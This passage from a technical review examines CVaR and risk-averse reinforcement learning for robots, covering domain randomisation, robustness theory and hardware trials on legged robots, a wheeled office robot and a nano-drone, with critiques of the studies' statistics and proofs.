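The quantile critic met every limit, while the Gaussian critic met none. The Gaussian critic exceeded the limit by a wide margin even at α = 1, where the coefficient on the standard deviation is zero and the shape of the distribution does not matter. Much of the quantile critic's advantage must therefore come from something other than a better model of the tail. Yang and colleagues suggest that learning quantiles may improve exploration and reduce overfitting.

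The quantile critic's safety also came with a much lower return. In CarButton, plain SAC earned a return of 21.36 with a mean cost of about 201. The quantile version at α = 0.5 reduced the mean cost to about 16, but its return was 0.64, so the car hardly did its task.

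## Why training on the tail can help under changed dynamics

A policy trained to handle the worst outcomes in simulation may also cope with errors in the simulator. For example, if the real gravel is looser than the simulated gravel, crashes become more common, and CVaR training already weights crashes as if they were more common than they are in simulation.

### An adversary with a limited budget

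As Majumdar and Pavone point out, CVaR is also a worst-case expected value over altered probabilities. In terms of returns, this dual form is

CVaR = min over ξ of E[ξR],

where an imaginary adversary gives every outcome a factor ξ between 0 and 1/α, and the factors average 1. At α = 0.1, raising policy B's crash probability from 0.05 to 0.5 gives 0.5 × 13 - 0.5 × 40 = -13.5, which is its CVaR.

Suppose the ramp's crash rate is 5 per cent in the simulator. If the real rate is at most 50 per cent, the ramp's real mean return is at least -13.5. At a real rate of 20 per cent, four times the simulated rate, the mean is 2.4. This equals the simulated CVaR at α = 0.25, which averages the worst quarter of simulated runs, because crashes are four times as common in that quarter as in all the runs. An engineer who thinks failures could be k times as common on the real machine therefore has a reason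 to choose α = 1/k.

In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, Chow, Tamar and colleagues extended this idea to errors in a model's transition probabilities. Their adversary multiplies the probability of each transition by a factor, and the product of these factors along any trajectory cannot exceed 1/α. They proved that the worst expected result under this limit equals the static CVaR at level α. At α = 0.1, the adversary could make one slip ten times as likely, or each of two slips on the same trip about 3.2 times as likely.

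The proof multiplies the factors along each trajectory into a single factor, which recovers the dual form. This works only if each factor can depend on the past, but the theorem as printed lets it depend only on the current and next states. For example, the delivery robot's two-leg plan "always ramp" has a CVaR of -4.5 at α = 0.1, but an adversary that can't tell at the junction whether the robot was late can lower the expected return only to 4.5. Tracking the remaining budget would give the adversary enough memory.

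Errors that affect every step, such as a wrong friction coefficient, use up the budget quickly. If each transition on some trajectory is 10 per cent more likely in reality than in the simulator, the trajectory's factor exceeds 10 after 25 steps, or 1.25 seconds at 20 control steps per second. The policy may still do well after that, but the theorem no longer guarantees it at α = 0.1.

Chow and colleagues tested robustness on a grid map with 80 obstacles. They computed policies on the original map, then shifted each obstacle to a neighbouring cell with probability 0.5. In 400 runs on shifted maps, the risk-neutral policy failed more than 120 times and the policy for α = 0.11 failed 5 times. On successful runs, the α = 0.11 policy's average cost was about 4 per cent higher than the risk-neutral policy's. Hau and colleagues' counterexample applies to the program that computed these policies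 but does not affect the failure counts.

### Events the simulator never produces

The dual form multiplies the probability of each event by a factor, so an event with probability zero keeps probability zero. No choice of α therefore protects against a crash that the simulator never produces.

Godbout, Raparthy and colleagues (2021) state this restriction explicitly in *ACREL*. They train the adversary as a second learner that may only shift probability among next states that were already reachable. After each transition, they take the state that occurred and divide the adversary's budget by the factor by which it had multiplied that state's probability. Both players optimise an ordinary expected return, so standard algorithms can train them. At the game's equilibrium, the agent's policy has the best CVaR.

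Events that are possible but far too rare in the simulator cause nearly the same problem. Suppose the ramp causes a crash once in 1,000 simulated crossings but once in ten real ones. At α = 0.1, the ramp's simulated CVaR is 12.47, so the robot takes the ramp, although its real mean is 7.7. The robot would choose the tarmac only if α were below about 0.018.

Hitting a shifted obstacle on the grid map was also impossible in training, because entering an empty cell had never ended a run. The theorem therefore does not explain the cautious policy's success. More likely, the policy had learned to keep its distance from obstacles because a slip could cause a collision, and that distance was often enough to avoid an obstacle that had moved by one cell.

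The adversary can also act only where the simulation is random. Physics simulators usually compute the next state deterministically, so the only sources of randomness are the starting position and the policy's own random actions. To protect a robot against errors in the simulated friction, an engineer therefore has to vary friction during training.

### Domain randomisation and EPOpt

Domain randomisation draws new values for quantities such as mass and friction at the start of each episode. The engineer's ignorance of the real friction is epistemic uncertainty, but in training it becomes another source of randomness, which CVaR can take into account.

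Plain domain randomisation maximises the average return over all the draws. Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, trained on the worst of them instead. Each update has three steps:

1. Draw 240 simulators and run one episode in each.
2. Keep the fraction α of episodes with the lowest returns.
3. Update the policy on those episodes with TRPO, an on-policy algorithm that limits the size of each update.

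Starting with a small α made learning unstable, so the first 100 of 200 updates used every episode. The method only approximates the CVaR gradient because it subtracts a baseline fitted to the returns in the tail, whereas Tamar and colleagues' formula subtracts VaR.

The tests used two simulated robots, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged runner. Hoppers trained with a single torso mass fell over when the mass changed even slightly. A policy trained on varied masses at α = 0.1 succeeded at almost every mass tested. A larger test varied mass, friction, joint damping and joint inertia. The table shows the hopper's returns over a grid of these settings.

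| Training | Mean | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator with average settings | 1710 | 352 | 414 | 1323 |
| Varied simulators, α = 1 | 3224 | 1198 | 1354 | 3461 |
| Varied simulators, α = 0.5 | 3122 | 984 | 1196 | 3430 |
| Varied simulators, α = 0.2 | 3097 | 1527 | 1833 | 3362 |
| Varied simulators, α = 0.1 | 3063 | 1618 | 2848 | 3286 |
| Varied simulators, α = 0.05 | 2889 | 1662 | 2633 | 2939 |

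Varying the simulator nearly doubled the mean without any risk measure. Training on the worst tenth then more than doubled the 10th percentile and lowered the mean by 5 per cent. Halving α lowered the mean by a further 6 per cent and did not clearly improve the tail. The results at α = 0.5 were worse than at α = 1 in every column, so either mild caution did not help here or the differences between training runs were large.

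Rajeswaran and colleagues also trained a hopper with a fixed torso mass while varying the other three quantities. It coped with a broad range of masses, though not as broad as when mass varied in training. A change in friction or damping may sometimes disturb the hopper much as a change in mass does. An engineer therefore may not have to anticipate every error exactly, but does have to vary something in training that has a similar effect.

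### Bad simulators and bad luck

EPOpt's stated objective ranks simulators by their mean return, but the algorithm runs only one episode in each, so a low return could come from either a difficult simulator or an unlucky episode. This ambiguity matters a great deal for the ramp but little for the hopper, whose physics involves hardly any chance.

Suppose half the simulated ramps have firm gravel and a crash rate of 1 per cent, and half have loose gravel and a rate of 9 per cent. The overall rate is still 5 per cent. If the learner ranks ramps by mean return, the worst tenth are all loose, and their mean is 8.23. If it ranks single trips, CVaR at α = 0.1 is -13.5. The robot takes the tarmac in both cases. Now suppose engineers measure the gravel and find that every ramp has a crash rate of 5 per cent. The mean for the worst tenth of ramps rises to 10.35, so a robot using that measure takes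 the ramp. CVaR over single trips stays at -13.5, so a robot using it still takes the tarmac.

*Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that measuring risk over possible models undervalues a policy on average, by an amount that grows with risk aversion and shrinks as data accumulate. A robot that is risk-averse only about its model will therefore eventually act as if it were risk-neutral.

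*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022) notes that ignoring chance within each model is natural when a policy will run many times, because good and bad runs average out. That argument might persuade a company with a thousand delivery robots but not the owner of a single robot.

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, apply one CVaR to both uncertainty about the model and chance within a model. The planner starts with a probability for each possible model and updates these probabilities from what it observes. Its decisions depend on the whole history, so it can take more or less risk as an episode proceeds. Rigter et al. prove that the adversary now divides its budget of 1/α between making bad models more likely and making bad luck within a model more likely.

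On the mixed ramps at α = 0.1, for example, the adversary can raise the probability of loose gravel from 0.5 to 0.9, a factor of 1.8. It can also raise the crash rate on loose gravel from 9 to 50 per cent, a factor of about 5.6. The product is 10, which uses the full budget. If the adversary also raises the crash rate on firm gravel to 50 per cent, the expected return is again -13.5.

In one experiment, a gambler starts with 10 units and has six chances to bet, but does not know the probability of winning. The prior for that probability has a mean of 10/11, with a small chance that the game is very unfavourable. A planner that used only the mean would calculate the probability of six straight losses as about one in 1.8 million. Under the full prior it is about 1.9 per cent, because an unfavourable game stays unfavourable for the whole episode. At α = 0.03, the planner that used only the mean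 had a CVaR of 0, while the one that used the full prior reached 9.98.

The same reasoning applies to domain randomisation. If the simulator drew a new friction value at every step, high and low values would largely cancel out, and the policy would never face a whole episode on slippery ground.

The Bayesian planner is slow: in a small road-navigation task, it needed more than four minutes of computing per episode at α = 0.03. Its optimality proof extends the risk-level method of Chow and colleagues, so the proof appears to have the same flaw that Hau and colleagues found in that method.

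### Narrowing the range of simulators

A wide range of simulators is more likely to include the real machine, but it also forces the policy to prepare for machines that don't exist. Rajeswaran and colleagues narrowed the range with data from the target, which in their test was another simulator. After each episode, they gave more weight to the simulator settings that best explained the motion they observed, then retrained the policy. Although their first guess at the settings was far off, the hopper moved forward without falling after 5 episodes on the target and had a good policy after 11. TRPO starting from scratch would have needed more than 20,000 episodes.

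*Robust Policy Learning over Multiple Uncertainty Sets* (Xie, Sodhani and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that narrows the range while the robot acts, without retraining. In the main example, a simulated arm has to put a peg into one of two boxes, and the nearer box accepts only small pegs. The arm can quickly learn how far it moves for a given command, but it can learn the peg's size only by trying a box.

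SIRSA trains several networks to estimate the unknown quantities from recent motion. The average of their estimates sets the centre of the new range of simulator settings, and their disagreement sets its width. An off-policy critic then predicts the mean return for each sample of settings from that range, and the actor learns to raise the average of the lowest predictions. Because the critic predicts a mean, SIRSA's CVaR accounts for uncertainty about the machine but not randomness within a simulator. Training the networks requires the true settings, which a simulator can supply.

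Tests with a simulated point moving around a roundabout supported estimating some unknowns and being cautious about others. Estimation worked better than caution when only the point's speed was unknown, but caution worked better when only the roundabout's size was unknown, because the point could have measured the size only by colliding.

The table gives the peg results, averaged over ten training runs. For each range of settings, the testers drew 50 simulators and recorded the worst and mean returns.

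| Method | Worst return | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| EPOpt on the full range | 43.2 | 75.1 |
| EPOpt, given the narrower range | 70.6 | 96.9 |
| Estimation without CVaR | 73.7 | 101.3 |
| SIRSA | 83.4 | 109.5 |

Narrowing the range accounted for most of the improvement. CVaR's contribution is the difference between the last two rows, which is only about one and a half standard errors for the worst return. Xie and colleagues also reported each CVaR method at the best of four risk levels, while the method without CVaR had no risk level to tune. The best level for the peg was α = 0.5, and lower levels made the arm too conservative.

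### Caution without varied simulators

Other researchers train in a single simulator and rely on the risk measure alone. *Improving Robustness via Risk Averse Distributional Reinforcement Learning* trained policies with an off-policy distributional critic, then added noise to the motor commands of three simulated walking robots. On one robot, every cautious policy beat the risk-neutral one at all noise levels. On the other two, the best settings were α = 0.9 and α = 0.5, so fairly mild caution was enough.

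Ying, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk*, tried to explain such results with a bound. If the dynamics change, the expected return changes by at most

2γ/(1 - γ) × D × (value of the best state - value of the worst state).

D is the largest total variation distance between the old and new next-state distributions, which is the most that any event's probability can differ between the two. If the crash rate rises from 5 to 6 per cent, D is 0.01. With γ = 0.99, the bound then allows a loss of almost twice the gap between the best and worst states, so it is very loose.

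Training can influence only one part of the bound, the gap between the values of the best and worst states. Raising the value of the worst state would shrink the gap, but that value is hard to estimate, and concentrating on it makes a policy too pessimistic. Ying and colleagues therefore use the CVaR of the return as a substitute, adding a CVaR constraint to PPO to create an algorithm called CPPO. But a policy that raises CVaR may raise the value of the best state just as much, leaving the gap unchanged, so the theorem motivates CPPO but doesn't prove that it is robust. In their tests on simulated robots, CPPO withstood changes in both the dynamics and the robot's observations better than other on-policy methods.

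*Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2025) generates bad episodes instead of waiting for them. The method trains a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a complete trajectory in many small steps. Each step is pushed towards a lower predicted return, and the policy trains on the resulting trajectories. The size of the push is chosen to keep each trajectory's factor within 1/α. However, the formula reaches that limit at the centre of each shifted step, and random draws further out can exceed it, so α sets the adversary's strength only approximately.

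The policies trained with fixed physics on five simulated tasks. In tests with altered mass, friction, gravity or motor strength, the new method usually beat PPO, CPPO and domain randomisation. The fairest comparison is with PolyGRAD, the same kind of diffusion method without the adversary. With the original physics, the new method's mean return was higher than PolyGRAD's on three tasks, tied on one and 2 per cent lower on the hopper. The new method was also more robust to large changes in the physics.

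Its returns still fell under extreme changes on some tasks. Foffano and colleagues suspect this is because the model generates trajectories that are difficult but still plausible under the original physics. Their explanation fits the dual form, in which the adversary can only reweight events that the training physics allows.

An adversary can also be too strong to learn from. In ordinary adversarial training, a second policy disturbs the robot to reduce its return. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* that this disturbance often leaves the robot lying on the ground. They penalise the adversary when the robot is already in danger, such as when its torso is too low, so that the attacks weaken. On a simulated running task with five training runs, this gave higher and steadier returns than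 constant attacks. Stronger attacks in dangerous states made training much worse.

Their measure of danger is a hand-built formula, not CVaR, but the problem resembles the "blindness to success" that Greenberg and colleagues found. A learner that sees only failures has no example of what to do instead. (The method is called RACER, but it is unrelated to Stachowicz and Levine's rally-car system.)

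### The cost in average return

The loss in average performance from risk-averse training varied greatly between tasks. In the table, the tail is the 10th percentile for the hopper, CVaR at the stated α for betting and navigation, and the worst of 50 simulators for the peg. Each pair of figures gives the risk-neutral result first.

| Task | α | Mean return | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.1 | 3224 → 3063 | 1354 → 2848 |
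| Peg insertion | 0.5 | 101.3 → 109.5 | 73.7 → 83.4 |
| Betting | 0.2 | 59.4 → 46.8 | 17.1 → 20.1 |
| Betting | 0.03 | 59.4 → 10.0 | 0 → 10.0 |
| Road navigation | 0.2 | 50.2 → 38.3 | 21.5 → 27.8 |
| Road navigation | 0.03 | 50.2 → 29.6 | 5.6 → 23.5 |

No cautious policy can have a higher mean return than the best risk-neutral policy on the training distribution. If caution raises the mean return, as it seems to have done in the peg task, the risk-neutral learner had probably not found its best policy. Falling also ends a hopper's episode early, so a policy that falls less often improves both its mean return and its worst returns.

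Betting and road navigation involve a real conflict between mean return and tail return. A fast road is usually better but occasionally much worse, and training can't change that. At α = 0.2, the planner gave up more than a fifth of its mean return on both tasks. At α = 0.03, the gambler kept its 10 units by hardly ever betting, although its chance of winning each bet in an average game was 91 per cent.

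## Policies trained in simulation and run on robots

Risk-averse training often helps simulated robots cope with changed physics. A physical robot is a harder test because researchers don't choose how it differs from the simulator. At least five physical robots have run risk-sensitive policies trained in simulation, each without further training on the robot.

| Robot | Learner | Risk measure | Test on the robot | Risk-neutral comparison on the robot |
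|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled office robot | Off-policy | CVaR | Two runs of a 53.7 m course per agent | Soft actor-critic |
| Crazyflie nano-drone | Off-policy | CVaR, with α changing in flight | Flights among obstacles | Risk-neutral policy |
| ANYmal, four legs | On-policy | Wang | 45 attempts at two steps | Same policy at its neutral setting |
| Aliengo, four legs | On-policy | CVaR | Pushes, loads and a missed step | None |
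| Go2, four legs | On-policy | Mean, with a CVaR constraint | 15 trials per policy in each of three settings | PPO |

### An office robot with adjustable caution

Choi, Dance and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, trained a wheeled robot to follow waypoints through cluttered offices. Their method, RC-DSAC, is a version of DSAC that takes α as an adjustable input, as WCPG does. Training took 5,000 episodes in 500 randomly generated simulated environments.

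The test on the real course compared RC-DSAC with risk-neutral SAC and two DSAC agents, each trained at a single risk level. SAC collided five times over its two runs, while every other agent collided at most once. The DSAC agent trained at α = 0.25 was the slowest. NAVER LABS, the company behind the project, reports in *Risk-Sensitive Robot Navigation* (2021) that this agent wavered from side to side whenever it approached an obstacle.

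Two runs per agent are too few to attribute SAC's collisions to its lack of a risk measure. If SAC and another agent were equally likely to collide, SAC would have at least five of their six collisions by chance about 11 per cent of the time. SAC also lacked a distributional critic, which can improve learning even for an agent that maximises the mean. Comparing RC-DSAC at different risk levels is a fairer test of caution, but there were too few collisions on the real robot to do this. In simulation, with 500 episodes per agent, RC-DSAC had fewer collisions but a lower return at α = 0.25 than at higher values of α.

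At α = 0.25, RC-DSAC also earned much more reward in simulation than the DSAC agent trained only at that level. Perhaps the shared network learned from training at less cautious settings that it could get past obstacles safely. But every agent averaged more than 0.15 collisions per simulated episode. NAVER LABS calls this rate disappointing and blames it partly on the sparse, low-cost sensors. Every collision had the same penalty of 10, so the reward did not discourage violent collisions more than gentle ones.

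### A nano-drone that adjusts its own caution

*Adaptive Risk-Tendency* (Liu, van Kampen and de Croon, 2022) describes a way to automate the choice of α for a Crazyflie, a very small quadcopter. Its four lasers point forwards, backwards, left and right, so it cannot detect obstacles between the beams. The drone learned with IQN in a two-dimensional simulator that treated it as a point and carried out its velocity commands instantly. Each episode had new obstacles and a random α.

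In flight, the drone measures how widely the critic's predicted returns spread below their median. If the spread grows, α falls. Liu and colleagues describe this as a forecasting method that adjusts two weights after each step, in response to the latest change in the spread. These changes simply add up, so at the paper's settings the rule reduces to

α = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + exp(x - c)),

where x is how far the spread has risen since the start and c is a constant set by the initial weights. The rule therefore does not forecast anything. It also measures danger relative to the starting point, so a drone that takes off among obstacles may treat their level of uncertainty as normal.

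The table gives simulated results for 100 environments with 12 obstacles each. The remaining episodes ended in a collision or ran out of time.

| Policy | Reached the goal | Collided | Ran out of time | Average flight time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1 | 57% | 41% | 2% | 8.1 s |
| α = 0.5 | 66% | 28% | 6% | 9.5 s |
| α = 0.25 | 67% | 25% | 8% | 13.2 s |
| α = 0.1 | 59% | 17% | 24% | 18.5 s |
| Adaptive α | 70% | 15% | 15% | 11.8 s |

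*Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale*, a 2026 survey of tiny drones, reports that the adaptive policy had a higher success rate than fixed policies. But its lead over the policy fixed at α = 0.25 was only three percentage points, which could easily be chance in 100 environments. Its clearer advantage is that the drone collided about as rarely as it did with α fixed at 0.1, while flying much faster.

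Liu and colleagues report that the adaptive policy also outperformed risk-neutral and risk-averse policies in real flights. A motion-capture system tracked the drone with external cameras and supplied its position and distance from the goal.

In *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) object to rules that set α from a sensor reading or a measure of spread. Similar observations can hide very different winds, currents or obstacles, so the signal may be missing when the robot is most at risk. Their agent evaluates each action under a set of weightings of the predicted quantiles and picks the one with the highest worst-case value. They report fewer collisions and more completed tasks across simulated environments and vehicle platforms.

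During training, Zhang and colleagues also vary the weights at random so that the agent experiences different attitudes to risk, but the variation shrinks faster than one over the number of steps. After 1,000 steps it is below a thousandth of its starting size, so nearly all the training is risk-neutral unless the variation starts very large.

### ANYmal and the two steps

Schneider, Frey and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, trained ANYmal with distributional PPO. The policy takes a risk setting as an input, ranging from cautious to risk-seeking. They used the Wang measure. On the delivery robot's ramp, the most cautious setting used in training would raise the weight on a crash from 0.05 to about 0.44, roughly as much as CVaR does at α = 0.11.

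Schneider and colleagues also tried CVaR in simulation, where it did worst of all the variants of their method. They suspect that training was less stable because CVaR ignores the better outcomes. Each variant had only one training run, so this result is tentative.

On the real robot, they commanded ANYmal to walk up a step at 1.2 m/s and recorded whether it refused, tried and failed, or climbed. The paper's text gives seven tries per setting on the lower step and eight on the higher one, but its percentages fit only the reverse. They correspond to these counts:

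| Setting | 27 cm: refused | 27 cm: failed | 27 cm: climbed | 41 cm: refused | 41 cm: failed | 41 cm: climbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Neutral | 1 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Risk-seeking | 0 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 7 | 0 |

The risk setting changed what the robot did. At the higher step, the cautious policy refused six times out of seven, while the other two policies never refused. Refusing was the right choice, because all 15 attempts at that step failed.

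On the lower step, however, the cautious policy failed in four of six attempts and the risk-seeking policy in three of eight. These numbers are small, but there is no sign that caution made the robot better at climbing, and it mainly made the robot try less often.

The hardware trials did not include an ordinary PPO policy. In simulation, distributional PPO without a risk measure scored 27.62 and ordinary PPO scored 27.86, with ten trained policies for each. The distributional critic alone therefore seems to make little difference to ANYmal's average performance.

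### Aliengo and the rare penalties

Shi, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion via Risk-Averse Policy Learning*, trained the 21 kg Aliengo with PPO, a quantile critic and CVaR at α = 0.5. They also added random penalties to the simulator. Whenever the robot's tilt, joint speed, joint acceleration or torque passed a threshold, it had a 1 in 10,000 chance per step of receiving a large penalty. They intended the penalties to lower the tail of the return distribution while leaving the mean almost unchanged.

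At α = 0.5, CVaR at most doubles the weight of any outcome, so it can't make the artificial penalties matter much. The penalty for rolling by more than one radian is 100, or 0.01 per step on average, which CVaR can raise to at most 0.02. Matching the commanded speed earns up to 5 per step. The artificial penalties are therefore unlikely to explain the policy's robustness.

In simulation, a robot using the new policy landed successfully 92.7 per cent of the time when it walked off a 0.4 m platform. The rate was 14.4 per cent for PPO, 20.6 per cent for PPO with wider domain randomisation, and 43.5 per cent for RMA, which estimates the properties of the environment while walking. At 0.45 m the new policy's rate fell to 30.5 per cent, and no other policy exceeded 21.4 per cent. The baselines lacked both the quantile critic and the risk measure, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of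 CVaR.

The hardware evidence is qualitative. Shi and colleagues report that the real Aliengo recovered from strong pushes and a missed step, using only its internal sensors and an onboard computer. They don't report the number of trials or how a baseline policy performed on the robot, and a baseline might have recovered too.

### A CVaR constraint on a Go2

Zeng and Dixit (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, ran the most informative trials of the five, because ordinary PPO policies trained in the same simulator walked the same ground. Like CPPO, their method adds a CVaR constraint to PPO by penalising episodes with low returns. It differs from CPPO in two ways:

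- It clips the penalty, in the same style as PPO clips its own objective.
- It cuts episodes short and adds the critic's expected value for the rest, so the learner does not have to wait for each episode to end.

Training took about 15 minutes with 2,048 simulated robots in parallel. At α = 0.25, the method learned more slowly than PPO at first but finished with a similar mean return, while CPPO was unstable.

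The estimated tail leaves out bad luck after the early cut-off, because the critic predicts a mean. The clip also appears to work in the wrong direction as printed, because the penalty pushes the probability of bad actions down, but the clip takes effect only if that probability has risen. If the code matches the formula, the improvement over CPPO probably comes from the shortened episodes.

The constraint's limit, unusually, follows a moving average of the policy's own VaR. CVaR is normally below VaR, so once returns level off the policy can't satisfy the constraint, and the multiplier λ keeps rising until it reaches a preset cap. In practice the method is close to maximising the mean plus a fixed multiple of CVaR, and it doesn't guarantee that CVaR will stay above any particular value.

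Zeng and Dixit trained policies on flat ground at five risk levels, plus a PPO policy, and then changed the simulation in eight ways. They used ten training runs per policy and 1,000 parallel simulations for each.

| Change in the simulator | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Drifting error in the measured velocity | α = 0.05 |
| Joint commands delayed by 0.05 s | α = 0.05 |
| Rough ground, up to 10 cm | α = 0.05 |
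| Random pushes every 5 s | α = 0.05 |
| Different friction | α = 0.25 |
| Out-of-date observations | α = 0.25 |
| Wider range of joint gains | PPO |
| 20-degree slope | PPO |

In the first two tests, the policy at α = 0.05 had nearly twice PPO's mean return and CVaR. The paper's abstract gives this figure for unseen environments in general, but it holds in only two of the eight environments.

The team tested three policies on the real Go2 on flat ground, a ramp, and artificial grass with soft 11 cm football cones hidden underneath. A trial on the grass succeeded if the robot stayed on its feet and followed commands for 80 seconds. The time column shows how long the robot took or how long it lasted.

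| Setting | Policy | Success | Time | Reward per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | α = 0.05 | 100% | 18.0 s | 1.05 |
| Flat | α = 0.25 | 100% | 15.0 s | 1.31 |
| Flat | PPO | 100% | 12.0 s | 1.35 |
| Ramp | α = 0.05 | 55% | 19.0 s | 0.95 |
| Ramp | α = 0.25 | 70% | 12.5 s | 1.32 |
| Ramp | PPO | 30% | 7.4 s | 1.18 |
| Grass | α = 0.05 | 85% | 77.0 s | 1.01 |
| Grass | α = 0.25 | 60% | 59.2 s | 1.14 |
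| Grass | PPO | 55% | 64.2 s | 1.09 |

PPO was the fastest policy on flat ground and had the lowest success rate on both difficult surfaces. On the ramp, the policy at α = 0.05 was unable to climb in 30 per cent of its trials and failed in some other way in only about 15 per cent. Most failures at α = 0.25 came from drifting off the ramp, while PPO tended to lose its balance after unexpected contact.

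The paper reports 15 trials per policy in each setting, but 15 trials can't produce rates such as 55, 70 or 85 per cent. Rounding to the nearest 5 per cent doesn't explain the rates of 30 and 70 per cent. All the reported rates would be possible with 20 trials.

If there were 15 trials, the standard error of the difference between two of these rates is about 16 or 17 percentage points, so the 40-point gap between α = 0.25 and PPO on the ramp is unlikely to be due to chance. The 30-point gap between α = 0.05 and PPO on the grass is borderline, and the order of the two cautious policies on the ramp is uncertain. Repeated trials of the same trained policy do not measure how much the result would vary if the team retrained it.

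PPO performed best of the policies on the simulated slope but worst on the real ramp. The simulated slope was a tilted plane, without the edges and unexpected contacts of a real ramp, so it may have left out what made the ramp difficult.

### Letting a bandit choose α

No risk level was best everywhere, so Zeng and Dixit let the robot choose between the three policies while walking. They treated the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines by playing them. The robot runs one policy for a short episode, records the reward, and gives each policy the score

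score = μ + √(2v × log(3/δ)/N) + 3B × log(3/δ)/N.

Here μ and v are the mean and variance of the policy's rewards so far, N is the number of times the robot has tried the policy, B is the range of possible rewards, and δ is a small number that shrinks over time. The robot runs the policy with the highest score. The last two terms shrink as N grows, so they favour policies the robot has tried only a few times.

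In seven runs per surface, the bandit settled on PPO on flat ground and on α = 0.25 on the ramp, both within about two minutes. On the grass it stopped choosing α = 0.05, the policy with the best success rate, and chose the other two almost equally often.

The bandit made this choice because it maximises the training reward, which is mostly for following speed commands. On the grass, α = 0.05 earned the least per second. The ranking would probably have been different over a whole trial, since multiplying the reward per second by the robot's average time on its feet gives about 78 for α = 0.05, 70 for PPO and 67 for α = 0.25. But by the paper's definitions each bandit episode lasted ten control steps, or 0.2 seconds, so a fall had little effect on the average. The variance term also gives a temporary bonus to a policy with erratic rewards.

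Zeng and Dixit acknowledge that the bandit does not account for the risk of falling or favour safer policies with lower rewards. Longer episodes or a separate penalty for falls would help. Even with these changes, the robot has to try the less safe policies before it can reject them, so the bandit suits ground where a fall does little damage.

Other methods try to detect danger before the robot falls. Shi and colleagues switch between policies trained at α = 1 and α = 0.5 according to the interquartile range of the predicted return. On a simulated track with mixed terrain, the lower quartile, median and upper quartile of the return were all higher with switching than with any single policy. In the master's thesis *UPPS-RL*, Yang (2025) trains a separate network to estimate how close a four-legged robot is to an unsafe state. This estimate sets how cautiously the policy acts, and a recovery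 policy takes over when the estimate exceeds a threshold. The thesis reports only simulation results.

### Copying caution into a robot with a camera

A policy trained with perfect information can't run on a robot that sees only through a camera. One solution is distillation, in which a second policy learns to imitate the first. In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Manipulation*, Groom and colleagues used distillation for a simulated Toyota robot with an arm on a wheeled base. They did not test the resulting policy on a physical robot.

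The teacher policy learned with distributional PPO and received an exact scan of the heights around the robot, while the student received images from a depth camera. For the first 600 episodes, the teacher controlled the robot and the student learned to interpret the images. The student then took control and learned to match the action the teacher would have chosen. Training directly on depth images had failed, probably because rendering them took so much memory that each batch was too small.

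The student's training objective penalises the squared difference from the teacher's action and includes no measure of risk, so an error that would cause a crash counts no more than a harmless error of the same size. Even so, the students kept much of the teacher's caution. In the navigation task, the gap between teacher and student rewards stayed roughly constant across risk settings. In 800 attempts to pick up a cube at the edge of the robot's reach, cautious students had a better average over their worst 20 per cent of attempts, but risk-seeking students had a higher mean because they grasped sooner.

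These students learned from teachers that used the Wang measure. Groom and colleagues could not train a CVaR teacher to pick up the cube. Ordinary PPO also failed, so the task was already hard, but a risk-neutral teacher with the same kind of distributional critic succeeded. A plausible explanation is "blindness to success", since early in training nearly every grasp fails.

CVaR worked for navigation, but performance fell sharply when α was below 0.05. The critic had 200 quantiles, so at α = 0.01 the estimate depended on only two of them.

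### Caution that fades as the robot learns

*Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (Han and Feng, 2026) reduces the robot's caution as it learns about its surroundings. An encoder network condenses recent experience into a latent embedding, a short list of numbers that describes the current environment, and the policy takes it as an input. At first the estimate is poor, so the robot chooses actions by the upper tail of their predicted safety costs. As data arrive, the tail widens towards the full distribution. α, which sets the width of the tail, therefore depends on epistemic uncertainty, although the cost distribution itself describes chance.

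The paper's title refers to sim-to-real deployment, but the "real" environments were a second set of simulators with different physics. The tests used a point robot among hazards and a car in traffic.

| Method | Point robot: cost (limit 10) | Point robot: reward | Car: cost (limit 20) | Car: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator | 29.6 | 91.4 | 31.0 | 284 |
| Domain randomisation | 35.9 | 83.2 | 21.6 | 405 |
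| Adversarial training | 24.1 | 12.9 | 27.8 | 366 |
| SPiDR | 11.2 | 43.4 | 18.5 | 280 |
| Embedding with fading caution | 8.9 | 49.6 | 16.8 | 365 |

SPiDR trains with a pessimistic estimate of the safety cost. Only the new method met both limits, though the car's rewards varied too much to rank the methods by reward. When Han and Feng removed the extra caution but kept the embedding, the point robot's cost started above the limit and fell as the estimate improved, so the caution mattered mainly at the start.

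The safety theorem does not cover that early period, because it guarantees that a sufficiently cautious setting exists only once the robot has collected some minimum amount of data. It also assumes that the real environment lies within the range used for training. The schedule for relaxing caution also comes from simulations, so on a physical robot, an error in the simulator could affect both the policy and the rule for when to trust it.

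### Laboratory aids and randomised training

The Go2 also relied on motion capture to measure how fast it was moving and turning. Outdoors, it would have to estimate its speed from its legs and internal sensors, and the errors could build up. Zeng and Dixit's simulated test with a drifting velocity error resembles this problem, and the policy at α = 0.05 did better in that test. The laboratory trials may therefore understate how much caution would help in the field. ANYmal mapped the steps with its own sensors, so its results depend less on laboratory equipment.

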